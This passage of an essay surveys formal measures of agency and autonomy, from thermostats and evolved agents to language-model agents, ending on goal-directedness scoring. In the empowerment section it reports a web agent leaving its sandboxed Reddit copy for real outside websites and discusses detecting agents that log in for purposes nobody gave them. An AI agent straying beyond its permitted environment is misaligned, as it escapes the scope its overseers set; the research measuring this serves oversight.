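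The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls that reward function "just silly", but more sensible ones cause the same problem. For example, a thermostat might switch the heating on below 20 degrees and off above that. This policy is good for earning a point for every minute the room spends near 20 degrees, and perfect for earning a point every time the thermostat follows its rule, whatever happens to the room. A machine rewarded for the room's temperature would have a goal in the outside world, unlike one rewarded for following its rule, but the two would behave identically as long as the heating worked.

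Researchers have not removed the ambiguity. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still describes the problem as ill-posed and gives the all-zero reward as an example. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains under each of the most common models of how behaviour relates to reward. Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that preferring simple goals doesn't settle the matter either if the system might be irrational. For example, someone who loses every game of chess could be a terrible player trying to win or a good one trying to lose.

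Behaviour alone never determines a system's goal. To identify the goal, an observer must also either assume which goals are plausible or run an experiment that changes the system's circumstances.

### One thermostat, two boundaries, two goals

Abel and colleagues use the zero-reward result as part of their argument that agency depends on a reference frame. They argue that applying any of the conditions for agency that Barandiaran and his co-authors proposed first requires a choice. To show that the boundary between an agent and its surroundings is a choice, they borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. When a person holds a stick, it may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it.

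The choices of boundary and goal can change the verdict on a thermostat. Suppose a homeowner sets hers to 20 degrees and then gives a party. The crowded room feels stuffy at 20, so she turns the dial down to 17. An observer could draw the boundary around the box on the wall, or around the box and the homeowner together, and could ask about either of two goals:

| Boundary | Goal: room at 20 degrees | Goal: comfortable people |
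|---|---|---|
| The box alone | Pursues it until somebody moves the dial | Does not pursue it, since nothing in the box detects discomfort |
| The box and the homeowner | Gives it up when the room feels stuffy | Pursues it |

Nobody needs to disagree about what happened at the party to get these different answers.

Whether the box meets the other two conditions also depends on what the observer chooses to count. An observer who considers only the room's temperature and the heating will conclude that cold air switches the heating on. If the observer also includes the box's setting, the box is part of the cause. The box adapts all day if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but never adapts if only a change in its rule counts.

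Some of this is less troubling than it looks. The box alone and the box plus the homeowner are different systems, so it is no surprise that they pursue different goals. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that their case doesn't rest on boundaries alone. They also acknowledge that their argument is purely philosophical. They have not defined a reference frame mathematically or formally proved that agency depends on one.

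There is a larger gap, I would suggest to anyone tempted by the word "arbitrary", which they use for these choices.

Abel and colleagues mostly show that some systems count as agents under some plausible choices of frame but not under others. Other systems might get the same verdict under every plausible choice. A healthy adult seems to be an agent whether or not her glasses count as part of her, and whichever sensible test of adaptation one uses. If so, frame-dependence is mainly a problem for borderline cases such as thermostats. Abel and colleagues leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and suggest that predictive power might supply one.

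### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as something that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. Someone could test a thermostat by rewiring the heating so that the "on" signal cools the room. If the thermostat pursues a warm room rather than merely following its rule, it would change when it sends that signal. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks water well, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

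In their worked example, a mouse starts on the middle of three icy squares. It reaches the square it heads for with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it heads left, its chance is 0.3.

Now suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse ends up where it was heading only a quarter of the time, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this. Its chance of reaching the cheese by heading right is now 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. A mouse that is after the cheese will start heading left to slide right, while a mouse that heads right only out of habit will keep doing so.

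These experiments can also separate goals from means. If the experimenter breaks the link between where the mouse ends up and whether it gets cheese, the mouse should stop reacting to changes in the ice. That would show that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

An ordinary thermostat fails the test. If someone rewires the heating so that the "on" signal cools the room, the thermostat still sends that signal when the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues point out that its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. They take the same view of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which stop adapting once training ends. People pass easily because someone can tell them what has changed.

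The test therefore puts thermostats below the line and adult humans above it, and it is practical to run. But the line is low. A thermostat would apparently pass if an engineer added a few instructions that made it reverse its signal whenever the room got colder after a call for heat, yet few people would say that it made its own decisions. The test could also miss an agent that can't act. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out that a brain keeps its capacity for agency even when the body can't carry out its intentions.

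The result of the test also depends on the choice of reference frame. Some learning systems have an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model of such a system contains two agents, because the actor adapts to the critic's scores and the critic adapts to the actual rewards. A coarser model contains one agent, and Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate. Their rules for choosing variables, such as the requirement that it be clear how to measure and change each one, narrow the choice of frame but don't determine it. Their procedure also wrongly assigns all the decisions to a single agent when a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, a fault they hope to fix.

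### Beliefs that obey Bayes' theorem

The causal test requires no knowledge of what is inside the system. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) instead assume that an observer knows exactly how the system's internal state changes, and ask whether its internal states can consistently be interpreted as beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which a decision-maker must act to earn rewards without seeing the full state of the world.

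Their check has two parts. When the system receives an input, the belief the observer assigns to its new state must follow from the old belief by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The system's output must also always be the best action, given that belief and the goal the observer has assigned.

They illustrate it with a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1. The observer reads this number as the probability the machine assigns to the world being in state 1 rather than state 2. If the number is 0.5 and the machine receives input 1, its rules change the number to 0.648.

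To check this against Bayes' theorem, the observer uses the model of the world that comes with the interpretation. In that model, the machine's current action leaves the world in state 1 with probability 0.45. Input 1 arrives 90% of the time in state 1 and 40% of the time in state 2. The revised probability of state 1 is therefore

(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.405 / 0.625 = 0.648,

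which matches. The match has to hold for every number and every input, and it does. The machine also changes its output when the number reaches 0.1188, which is where the best action changes.

If the machine's rules had moved the number to 0.7 instead, this interpretation would have failed, so the physical facts constrain what an observer can attribute to the machine. But the attributed beliefs don't have to be true, and the two-state world might exist only in the interpretation. Biehl and Virgo accept this because reasoning can be consistent and still start from a wrong model. They define an agent as a system paired with an interpretation.

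The check would be too strict as a threshold because it requires exact Bayesian updating and optimal action, which people don't manage. Biehl and Virgo don't propose it as a general test, and say they chose their assumptions for precision rather than realism.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, work from behaviour alone and get a verdict by adding assumptions. They compare two explanations. A device responds to its inputs according to a table, perhaps with some errors. An agent has a goal and usually takes the best available action toward it. If *D* is the probability of the observed behaviour under the device models and *A* is its probability under the agent models, and the observer starts out with no preference between them, then

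P(agent, given the behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle picks its move from what is in front of it and what it did last. With six kinds of cell and four moves, that makes 24 situations and 4^24, or about 280 trillion, possible tables. As an agent, it wants to reach one of the balloons. Their results imply roughly these odds:

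| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | Over 900 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would do | Agent | About 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

In another run, the triangle seemed to be heading for the magenta balloon but then turned and went to the green one. The agent explanation is favoured by hundreds of trillions to one if the agent models allow for a change of goal, but the device explanation is favoured by about a trillion to one if they don't. Two observers using different models could therefore watch the same path and disagree, each practically certain, though they would agree if they used the same models.

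The result also depends on which goals are on the list. The list included only the balloons, so the circling triangle did not count as having the goal of running in circles.

Orseau and colleagues also considered an observer who counts every possible program as a device. Such a program could contain a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device would take at most a fixed amount of extra text. To keep the two explanations apart, they suggest also penalising devices for the time they take to compute. This is a formal version of the problem with Dennett's Martians and with List's appeal to feasible explanations, because whether a system counts as an agent then depends on how much computing the observer can do.

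Kenton and colleagues object that the method uses only what a system actually does, so it might classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. They add that when a system makes just one yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already too short for a goal to shorten.

### A goal for every machine

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) raises a more general problem. It describes a system by how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. If no other behaviour would give a higher chance of succeeding at least once in some imagined environment where success sometimes occurs, an observer can consistently treat the system as an agent that believes it is in that environment and wants that success.

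Every system meets this condition for some environment. For example, if nothing the system does affects success, all behaviour is equally good, much as it is with a reward of zero. A stricter condition, which could be used to exclude such trivial cases, requires the system's behaviour to be the only best one. McGregor and colleagues found that the systems that meet it are exactly the deterministic ones, which always respond to the same history in the same way.

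The proof is short. For any deterministic machine, we can define an environment in which a single departure from the machine's behaviour makes success impossible, so that behaviour is the only optimal one. A machine that picks between two actions at random can't be uniquely optimal, because if the mixture is optimal, always taking one of the actions is just as good. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), gives the full treatment.

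A stopped clock therefore counts as an agent that believes it will lose everything if its hands move. McGregor and colleagues describe the result as a kind of "no-go theorem" for the hope of identifying agents by testing for some special pattern of behaviour.

They also show that an observer can't easily separate beliefs from goals. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of having already succeeded but can't tell whether it has. Action A would bring success only if the agent has already succeeded, and a second success is worthless. The agent should therefore take action B, which will help if it hasn't succeeded yet. An observer who ignored the goal would conclude that the agent thought it had probably failed.

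The theorem permits absurd attributions, such as the one about the clock, though McGregor and colleagues admit that these will rarely if ever be useful. Their theory can't yet rank attributions, but they suspect that limits on memory and computing could help. The causal test excludes the clock because it shows the same time whatever effect that has. Orseau and colleagues limit the possible goals to four balloons. Because of the theorem, an unrestricted search for agents in behaviour fails, and anyone who restricts the search has to justify the restriction.

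### Is agency like velocity?

A passenger walking forward on a train moving at 100 km/h might be moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the platform. Velocity depends on the frame of reference but isn't a matter of opinion, and the same could be true of agency.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defends a position of this kind. Its definition of an agent depends on which features of a system one tracks, over what period, and how the system maintains itself. The paper treats these choices as part of specifying the object of study, and allows comparisons between systems only when the choices match.

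The comparison with velocity also helps answer an objection in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026). The objection is that if an outside agent must mark a system off from its surroundings, something must mark off that agent too, and so on forever. But the passenger moves at 105 km/h relative to the platform even if nobody is standing there. Similarly, the box on the wall would respond to temperature and not to discomfort even if nobody had drawn a boundary around it.

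But velocity has a rule for converting between frames, which here is to add 100, and some facts are the same in every frame, such as whether the train hits the buffers. Agency has so far lacked these advantages. Knowing that the box pursues 20 degrees does not let us work out whether the box and the homeowner together pursue comfort, and Abel and colleagues have not defined frames precisely enough for anyone to look for a conversion rule.

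The analogy with velocity fails completely if the choice of frame is arbitrary and includes what counts as a meaningful goal. Changing the criterion for goals changes what "agent" means, whereas "velocity" means the same thing whether it is measured from the train or the platform. Two people with different criteria are more like two people who agree that a man is 180 centimetres tall but disagree about whether he is tall. Setting a threshold requires a reason to prefer one criterion, and in all of these formal methods the observer supplies the criterion at the start.

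### Undecidable futures

Azadi (2025) proposes unpredictability in principle as a mark of autonomy, claiming in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* that any truly autonomous system gives rise to undecidable questions about its future. A type of question is undecidable if no single algorithm can answer every instance of it correctly. The classic example is whether a given computer program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936.

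Azadi defines a system as autonomous if it has internal states that don't depend only on its present input, generates actions partly from its own internal logic, and can read from and write to its environment. Azadi argues that such a system can use its environment as unlimited memory, the way a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, uses its tape, and so could run any program. An algorithm that could answer every question about the system's future could therefore tell whether any given program will eventually stop, which no algorithm can do.

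The weak step is the claim that any such system could run any program. Many thermostats meet all three conditions, since they remember when the boiler last ran, wait a few minutes before restarting it, and both sense and change the temperature. But a thermostat with a handful of internal states and an on-off switch can't run an arbitrary program, no matter how large the house is. Azadi's theorem about computing power also assumes that the system aims to achieve arbitrary goals. The result depends mostly on that assumption, which isn't part of the definition of autonomy.

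Real machines also have limited memory. A deterministic machine with a million possible states and no inputs must repeat a state within a million steps, and then it loops. Running it for that long shows whether it will ever reach a particular state. A laptop has far too many states for this to be practical, but the question is still decidable. If a brain and its surroundings also have a finite number of distinguishable states, the question is decidable for people too, and nobody is autonomous under the framework. Azadi acknowledges that the framework often assumes unlimited resources.

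Undecidability also occurs in systems that nobody considers autonomous. Rule 110, for example, has no goal and no environment to act on. It is a cellular automaton, like the Game of Life, but with a single row of cells. At each step, a cell that is off turns on if its right-hand neighbour is on, and a cell that is on stays on unless both its neighbours are on. Matthew Cook proved that this system can run any program if the row is long enough, so some questions about its future are undecidable.

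Rule 110 shows that an undecidable future isn't enough to identify a system as autonomous. This is consistent with Azadi's theorem, under which all autonomous systems have undecidable futures but other systems may have them too.

Chaotic systems are unpredictable for a different reason. In a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another), small errors in the measured starting position grow rapidly. If the error doubles every second, an error of one part in a million becomes as large as the measured quantity in about 20 seconds. But given the exact starting position, a computer could calculate where the pendulum will be at any stated time. Its motion can therefore be impossible to forecast in practice even though the question of where it will be is decidable and the pendulum has no agency.

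Azadi also asserts, citing Jaeger, that AI systems can't have genuine autonomy however complex they become. The three conditions don't support this claim, because a program that keeps notes, uses them to choose its next step and edits files meets all three. Azadi excludes AI by a separate stipulation, which the theorems don't support either.

List rejects the link between free will and unpredictability with an example. He dislikes alcoholic drinks, so he always orders a non-alcoholic one at restaurants. Friends who know this reason can predict his order, but it is still his choice. If he ordered at random, they would guess wrong more often and have less reason to think the order reflected what he wanted. In Orseau and colleagues' grid, too, the triangle that moved at random was the hardest to predict, and their method classified it as a device.

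## Measuring self-determination in simulated agents

One way to measure autonomy is to calculate how much of what a system does next depends on its own state and how much on its surroundings. For example, someone who had seen the menu but didn't know List's tastes would have to guess what he will order, because his choice depends partly on those tastes. Self-determination in this sense is a matter of degree, so researchers can start measuring it before anyone has agreed on a threshold.

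The usual tool is mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If a friend looks at a hidden coin and truthfully reports heads, the report carries 1 bit about the coin. If the friend gets one toss in ten wrong, each report carries about 0.53 bits, and if the friend is looking at a different coin, it carries no information about the hidden one.

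In 2008, Nils Bertschinger and colleagues used mutual information to define two measures of autonomy, which they called tentative. Write S for the system's present state, S′ for its next state and E for the present state of the environment. In their simplest form, the measures are

A0 = I(S′; S | E)

A* = I(S′; S)

where I stands for mutual information and the vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". So A0 is how much the system's present state helps somebody who can see the environment to predict the system's next state, and A* is how much it helps somebody who can't.

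### Four lamps

Suppose that the system is a lamp, and its whole environment is a coin that somebody tosses at every step. Four ways of wiring the lamp give these scores in bits:

| What the lamp does next | A0 | A* |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the coin (on after heads, off after tails) | 0 | 0 |
| Stays as it is, after a random start | 1 | 1 |
| Blinks on a timer, after a random start | 1 | 1 |
| Changes after heads, stays as it is after tails | 1 | 0 |

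The copying lamp scores zero because its present state is unrelated to the next toss. For the lamp that never changes and the lamp that blinks, the present state determines the next one regardless of the coin.

The last lamp computes a function called exclusive or (XOR). Someone who knows only that the lamp is on can't predict its next state, because the coin toss determines whether it changes. Someone who knows only that the coin landed heads can predict that the lamp will change, but needs its current state to know whether it will turn on or off. The lamp's current state therefore gives no information about its next state by itself, but gives a full bit once the result of the toss is known.

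A system with two states can score at most one bit, so the timer gets the maximum score. Timers with more states can score higher. A bedside clock that shows hours and minutes has 1,440 states, each of which fixes the next, and it scores about 10.5 bits on both measures for an observer who has no idea what time it shows. This score is correct, because the clock depends on its own state and not on the room. But a high score is not enough to show that something makes its own decisions.

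A score also depends on what the observer doesn't know. If the observer knows when the timer started, no uncertainty is left to reduce, and the blinking lamp scores zero even though nothing about the lamp has changed.

The XOR lamp is a lamp with a push button that somebody presses when a coin lands heads, and the two measures disagree about it completely. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that when a system and its environment act only in combination, one can't credit the result to either alone. They recommend A0 when there is no such combination and the system has no influence on its environment, and A* when the system fully controls its environment.

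### Who is driving whom

Following that advice requires knowing what controls what, which an observer may not be able to see. Suppose a beacon flashes on and off by itself and a lamp copies it one step later. In a second pair, the lamp flashes by itself and the beacon copies it. An observer would record the same alternating lights in both cases. Both lamps therefore score 1 on A* and 0 on A0, so A* overstates the autonomy of the lamp that copies, and A0 understates the autonomy of the lamp that flashes by itself.

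Someone can find out which pair it is by holding the beacon on. The lamp that copies the beacon will stay on too, while the other will keep flashing. Bertschinger and colleagues defined a causal version of their measure for this purpose. Using it requires knowing how the parts of the system interact.

The copying lamp also illustrates non-trivial informational closure, which is A* minus A0. A system is informationally closed if, once its current state is known, information about its environment doesn't help predict its next state. A clock in a sealed box is trivially closed because it doesn't interact with its surroundings. The lamp that copies the beacon is closed even though the beacon drives it, because the lamp's own state already shows what the beacon is doing. It scores 1 on this measure, and the push-button lamp scores −1.

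In *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010), Anil Seth proposed a version that is easier to apply to real data. Granger causality, a method widely used in economics, counts one series of measurements as a cause of another if its past improves predictions of the other. Seth instead measured how much a variable's own past improves predictions of its future, compared with predictions from its environment's past alone. He called the result G-autonomy. To calculate it, one fits a statistical model with only the environment's past, fits another that also includes the variable's own past, and takes the logarithm of the ratio of their error variances. In Seth's simulations of predators and prey, evolution increased their G-autonomy.

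Barnett, Barrett and Seth, in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, showed that Granger causality matches an information-theoretic measure when the data follow bell curves. G-autonomy has a similar link to A0, but its usual linear form would miss the push-button lamp, because adding up separate contributions from the lamp and the coin doesn't predict anything. Medical researchers now use the method too. *Assessment of cerebrovascular interactions and control in coronary artery disease patients* applies it to measurements from people under anaesthesia, where a high score for a circulatory signal is useful to a doctor but has nothing to do with making decisions.

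### Individuals without edges

Bertschinger also worked with the evolutionary theorist David Krakauer on using the measures to find individuals in biology. They wanted a method that would work for visitors to another planet, who couldn't assume that living things have membranes or reproduce. *The information theory of individuality* (2020) proposes that an individual is whatever carries information about itself from the past into the future. A high A* indicates an organism, while a high A0 indicates a colony, such as a community of microbes that depends on continual exchange with its surroundings.

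They interpreted the quantities differently in an earlier, 2014 version of the paper, where each organism was supposed to have a high A0 and a community a high A* minus A0. The formulas stayed the same, but they changed their minds about which one captures an organism.

XOR also makes it hard to separate the system's contribution from the environment's. Krakauer and colleagues measure environmental determination, which is how much information the environment adds about the system's next state when its current state is already known. The push-button lamp scores 1 on both this measure and A0, but its next state contains only 1 bit, so the same bit is credited in full to both the lamp and the environment. In their example of two bits that influence each other, colonial individuality and environmental determination become almost indistinguishable as this kind of joint influence gets stronger.

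The measures don't locate the edge of an individual either. Krakauer and colleagues suggest moving the boundary outward one variable at a time and checking whether the score rises, but they prove that neither A0 nor A* can fall when the boundary widens. A cat plus a clock in another house has a higher A* than the cat alone, because the clock adds its own bits. They conclude that the score would need a penalty for size, and that someone would have to choose the penalty, so the boundary would still depend on the observer. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses a stricter criterion for groups of species in a simulated ecosystem. A group counts as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if adding anything else makes the prediction worse.

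### Ninety-seven agents with the same success

Causal measures require a system whose workings are completely known. In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) obtained many such systems by simulating evolution. Each agent had four or five sensors, up to four hidden units that could process or store signals, and three motor units. Every unit was either on or off. Mutation and selection shaped both the wiring and the logic of each unit, so separate runs could produce different networks for the same task.

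The job was to follow a winding path on which symbols marked the left and right turns. There were three versions:

- In the fixed task, one symbol always meant left and the other always meant right.
- In the two-symbol task, the meanings changed at random between trials, so it helped to find out which was which and remember it.
- The four-symbol task also changed the meanings, but drew on four symbols.

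Albantakis ran evolution 50 times for each task and took one agent from the end of each run. Each run lasted 50,000 generations in the fixed task and 150,000 in the others. All 50 agents from the fixed task completed every path, as did 31 from the two-symbol task and 16 from the four-symbol task. These 97 agents also completed two paths that were not used in their evolution.

In all three tasks, some agents had hidden units that influenced one another in loops, while others had hidden units that passed signals in one direction only, apart from units that fed back to themselves. Agents from the fixed task used about two hidden units on average, and those from the other two tasks used more than three.

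Albantakis first calculated a version of A0 from the agents' recorded activity, taking the last four sensor readings as the environment. Agents from the fixed task scored close to 0 bits and agents from the other two scored about 1 bit, with very little variation within each task. The extra bit is probably the agent's memory of which symbol means left. The four-symbol agents did not score higher, since none of them used both of the sensors needed to tell four symbols apart. This version of the measure thus reflected what the task demanded but barely depended on how an agent met that demand. Bertschinger's own summary of the 2008 work for the Max Planck Society also reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory.

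It is unclear whether this memory should count. The agent learned the symbol's meaning from its surroundings, so the bit would probably disappear if the measure included more past sensor readings. Albantakis warns that with a long enough history, the measure might capture only random noise in the units. The same would presumably happen with people, since their goals and opinions also have outside sources. Albantakis thinks memory frees a system from its immediate surroundings and shouldn't be discounted altogether. That seems right, but researchers then have to decide how far back to look.

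A* was less uniform, and agents with loops scored highest in every task. But A* correlated at 0.99 with the entropy of the agents' activity, a measure of how varied their states were. In a system that follows fixed rules, A* is close to a measure of variety.

### Looking inside the agents

The causal measures differed between agents that did the same task. To calculate them, Albantakis put each agent into every possible state, including those it never reached on the path, and worked out what it would do next. Agents from the two memory tasks again scored higher overall on the causal version of A0, but scores now varied considerably among agents within a task.

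Another measure was the share of the direct causes of an agent's movements that lay in its hidden units rather than its sensors. This share varied widely in every task and did not correlate with any other proposed measure of autonomy. One agent from the fixed task had a large share of internal causes but little self-determination. This can happen because a hidden unit that only relays the last sensor reading is a direct cause of the movement, even though the environment determines what that unit does.

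Albantakis also measured closure, the degree to which a system forms a unit distinct from its surroundings, using integrated information (Φ), a quantity from a theory of consciousness. Φ measures how far the parts of a system constrain one another in ways that would be lost if the system were divided. If signals run in only one direction, later units have no effect on earlier ones, and Φ is zero. Two agents that solved the two-symbol task perfectly therefore differed in Φ. It was positive in the one with loops among all four of its hidden units and zero in the one without loops between units.

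Albantakis concludes that two systems with equivalent behaviour may differ widely in autonomy, because autonomy depends on how a system does what it does. This fits Block's lookup table argument, but the experiment supports Albantakis's conclusion less directly than it might appear to. The agents were equally successful but did not necessarily behave the same way, since some avoided the need for memory by taking extra steps. Agents without loops scored zero by definition, so the experiment could not have shown otherwise.

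A Φ above zero would be a useful threshold in that it marks a difference in kind, and anyone who knows a small system's wiring can check it. But two units that only copy each other already have a positive Φ, so an engineer could make a thermostat meet the threshold with a trivial addition. A large enough one-way network, which has a Φ of zero, can also reproduce what a looped network does over any fixed number of steps. Two robots could therefore make all the same choices for a year while only one of them met the threshold.

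The study also bears on Simon's ant, whose winding route was complex mostly because the beach was. Albantakis measured how hard it was to compress a record of each agent's activity, first on the path and then with the sensors frozen after a disturbance. The ranking of the tasks reversed between the two conditions. Albantakis takes this to suggest that the environment accounts for almost all of the complexity in the fixed-task agents' activity, whereas agents from the memory tasks could have produced more complex activity than the path required.

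### What training does to the score

Albantakis measured agents that had already stopped changing. In *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022) tracked the scores while agents learned from rewards.

Their first agent moved around a grid of 25 squares. Food appeared in the corners and sometimes vanished before the agent could reach it. The agent earned 10 points for reaching food and lost 1 for every move. It had no memory to measure, so the researchers defined its internal state as the corner or corners it was heading for. In preliminary tests they had used its location instead, and the results were hard to interpret.

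The second agent had to reproduce a repeating pattern, 2-1-1, while the symbols were sometimes hidden from it. It had a small neural network with a memory. Ingel and colleagues paused the training every 100 steps, recorded 600 moves, and sorted the contents of the memory into 15 bins to count how often one state followed another.

In both tasks, the autonomy scores mostly rose during training and then fell as the agent approached the best possible behaviour. Ingel and colleagues suggest that the scores fell because the best behaviour leaves fewer options open. When food rarely vanished, for example, the best policy was always to go after it. Anyone who could see the food could predict where the agent would head, and the agent's previous plan added no further information.

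This result makes it hard to treat the score as a measure of decision-making. A chess player who always finds the best move is still making decisions, even though someone who can also find that move could predict her play from the board alone. Under Kenton and colleagues' test, responding appropriately to changed circumstances is the sign of an agent, but on the grid the same responsiveness lowers the score. The score measures self-determination, while their test measures goal-directedness, and a capable agent can have a lot of one and little of the other.

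In the pattern task, autonomy grew as the agent had to rely more on memory if one reports A0 as a share of the total information about the agent's next state, but it shrank if one reports A0 in bits. When the researchers hid the symbols more than half the time, A0 made up most of the total, and when they hid them less often, it made up only a small part. The share grew because the total fell faster than A0 did.

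To test whether the scores were related to performance, Ingel and colleagues scrambled a fifth of the visible symbols. Among agents trained with the pattern mostly hidden, those whose memory contributed more information of its own performed better under scrambling. When the researchers instead changed the pattern to 2-2-2, most agents copied the new symbols when they could see them and went back to the old pattern when they couldn't, and the scores had no notable relation to success.

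Ingel and colleagues also tried to deal with the push-button lamp by using partial information decomposition, which splits A0 into unique information, which only the system's state provides, and synergistic information, which requires the system and environment together. The blinking lamp's bit is entirely unique, and the push-button lamp's bit is entirely synergistic. They suspect that the system's unique information may be the better measure of autonomy, but leave the question open. *Reconciling emergences* likewise objects that conditional measures such as A0 mix unique and synergistic information. Using only unique information would reduce the push-button lamp's score to zero, but the timer would keep its full score. Researchers also haven't agreed on a formula for the split, though the two that Ingel and colleagues tried gave similar results.

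### From twelve units to billions

Albantakis's agents had at most twelve units, which makes 4,096 possible states, few enough for a computer to work out what follows each one. Every further unit doubles the number. With 300 units there are about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Recording the system's activity instead of testing every state doesn't help much, because most states would never occur twice, so nobody could estimate what usually follows them. The units of modern networks also take continuous values, which researchers have to sort into bins before they can count states.

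Researchers who don't know where the system ends also have to consider many possible boundaries. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that n variables can be divided into a system and an environment in 2^n − 2 ways, which is more than a million for 20 variables. For such reasons, even recent work on agency often studies small systems. *From Prediction to Self* (2026) uses conditional mutual information to study minimal neural systems, and reports that a network's own actions carried information about what it would sense next before its internal state contained any readable record of having acted.

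Nobody seems to have calculated A0 or A* for a large language model, but in one case the answer follows from the design. *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (2025) considers how much a model's internal state helps predict its output for someone who knows all the text so far, including the model's replies. In a standard model, that text determines the internal state, so the state adds nothing to the prediction. The paper concludes that such models can't develop thoughts or make decisions internally.

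That conclusion goes too far. Even if the text determines the next word, the model still has to compute it, and the score of zero doesn't measure how much work the model does between reading the text and choosing a word. The zero also depends on counting the model's replies as part of its environment. An agent's notes to itself are more naturally part of the agent, much as a diary is part of how some people remember. If we count the replies that way, the model's past choices help predict its next ones, and the score is above zero. Some of that score would come from the random draw that such systems normally use to pick each word, so Albantakis's worry about noise applies here too.

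Researchers who study large networks have mostly measured a related property, the integration of information among a network's parts. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) looks for pairs of interacting parts in a language model that together carry information neither carries alone. Such pairs are most common in the model's middle layers. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) notes that this synergistic core is absent from untrained networks, and that disabling its parts harms performance on complex tasks more than disabling parts whose information others duplicate. This is good evidence that training produces integration. But the method examines only pairs, because a full analysis is intractable, so it could miss information that only three or more parts hold together. Integration among a model's parts is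 also different from independence from its surroundings.

The computation needed to calculate Φ also grows exponentially with the number of units. *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026) therefore replaces Φ with a quantity that takes less computation. It calculates this quantity for each word or part of a word that a model produces, and rewards the model for increasing it. The paper says that a high value doesn't imply consciousness. A high value also wouldn't be good evidence of autonomy in a model trained to score well.

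Empowerment is the closest thing to a working measure of self-determination for language-model agents. It is the mutual information between an agent's actions and the later states of its environment, so an agent has more of it if its choices make more difference to what happens. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimated it from text. Simple counting fails with text because it treats "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states. They instead trained a network to represent descriptions with the same meaning in similar ways, and checked the estimates on small puzzles where they could calculate the true values.

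On three of four groups of web-browsing tasks, models with higher empowerment also earned more reward. One model, however, had high empowerment but did badly on tasks involving a copy of Reddit, because in 40% of its attempts it went to outside websites, including the real Reddit. In a set of customer-service tasks that all the models nearly always failed, the smaller models had higher empowerment than the larger ones, because they invented a variety of invalid commands and got back a variety of error messages.

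This form of empowerment also depends on how much the agent's actions vary. An agent that always takes the same action in a given situation scores zero, however large the action's effects, because its action can be predicted from the situation alone. Song and colleagues produced variety partly by giving the agents many different goals, so the scores reflect the researchers' instructions as well as the agents.

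The method did pick out one kind of event that matters for oversight, the use of valid login details. Song and colleagues hid a username and password on a website and gave the agents tasks that required logging in. Typing valid details scored 0.27 bits on average, against −0.09 for invalid ones (the negative value comes from the approximation), although logging in earned no reward by itself. The estimate uses only what the agent sees, what it does and what happens later. An agent that logged in because a user had told it to would therefore get the same score as one that logged in for a purpose nobody had given it, if both then did the same things.

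## Testing language-model agents for goals

An agent may log in because a user told it to or for some reason of its own. Telling these cases apart requires proposing a goal and testing it against what the agent does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dennett's intentional stance to quantify how well a goal explains behaviour. Its measure is how much better we predict an agent's choices if we assume it pursues the goal than if we assume it chooses at random.

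### One choice, measured in bits

Suppose a mouse at a fork can smell which branch leads to cheese, and takes that branch 90% of the time. Someone who thinks the mouse chooses at random will give each branch a probability of 0.5, while someone who thinks it wants the cheese but makes mistakes can give the cheese branch 0.9.

MacDermott and colleagues score each prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did. Using base 2, so that the answer comes out in bits, the scores are

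goal: 0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1) = −0.47

chance: log₂(0.5) = −1

The goal improves the prediction by 0.53 bits, compared with 0 bits for a mouse that flips a coin and 1 bit for one that always finds the cheese.

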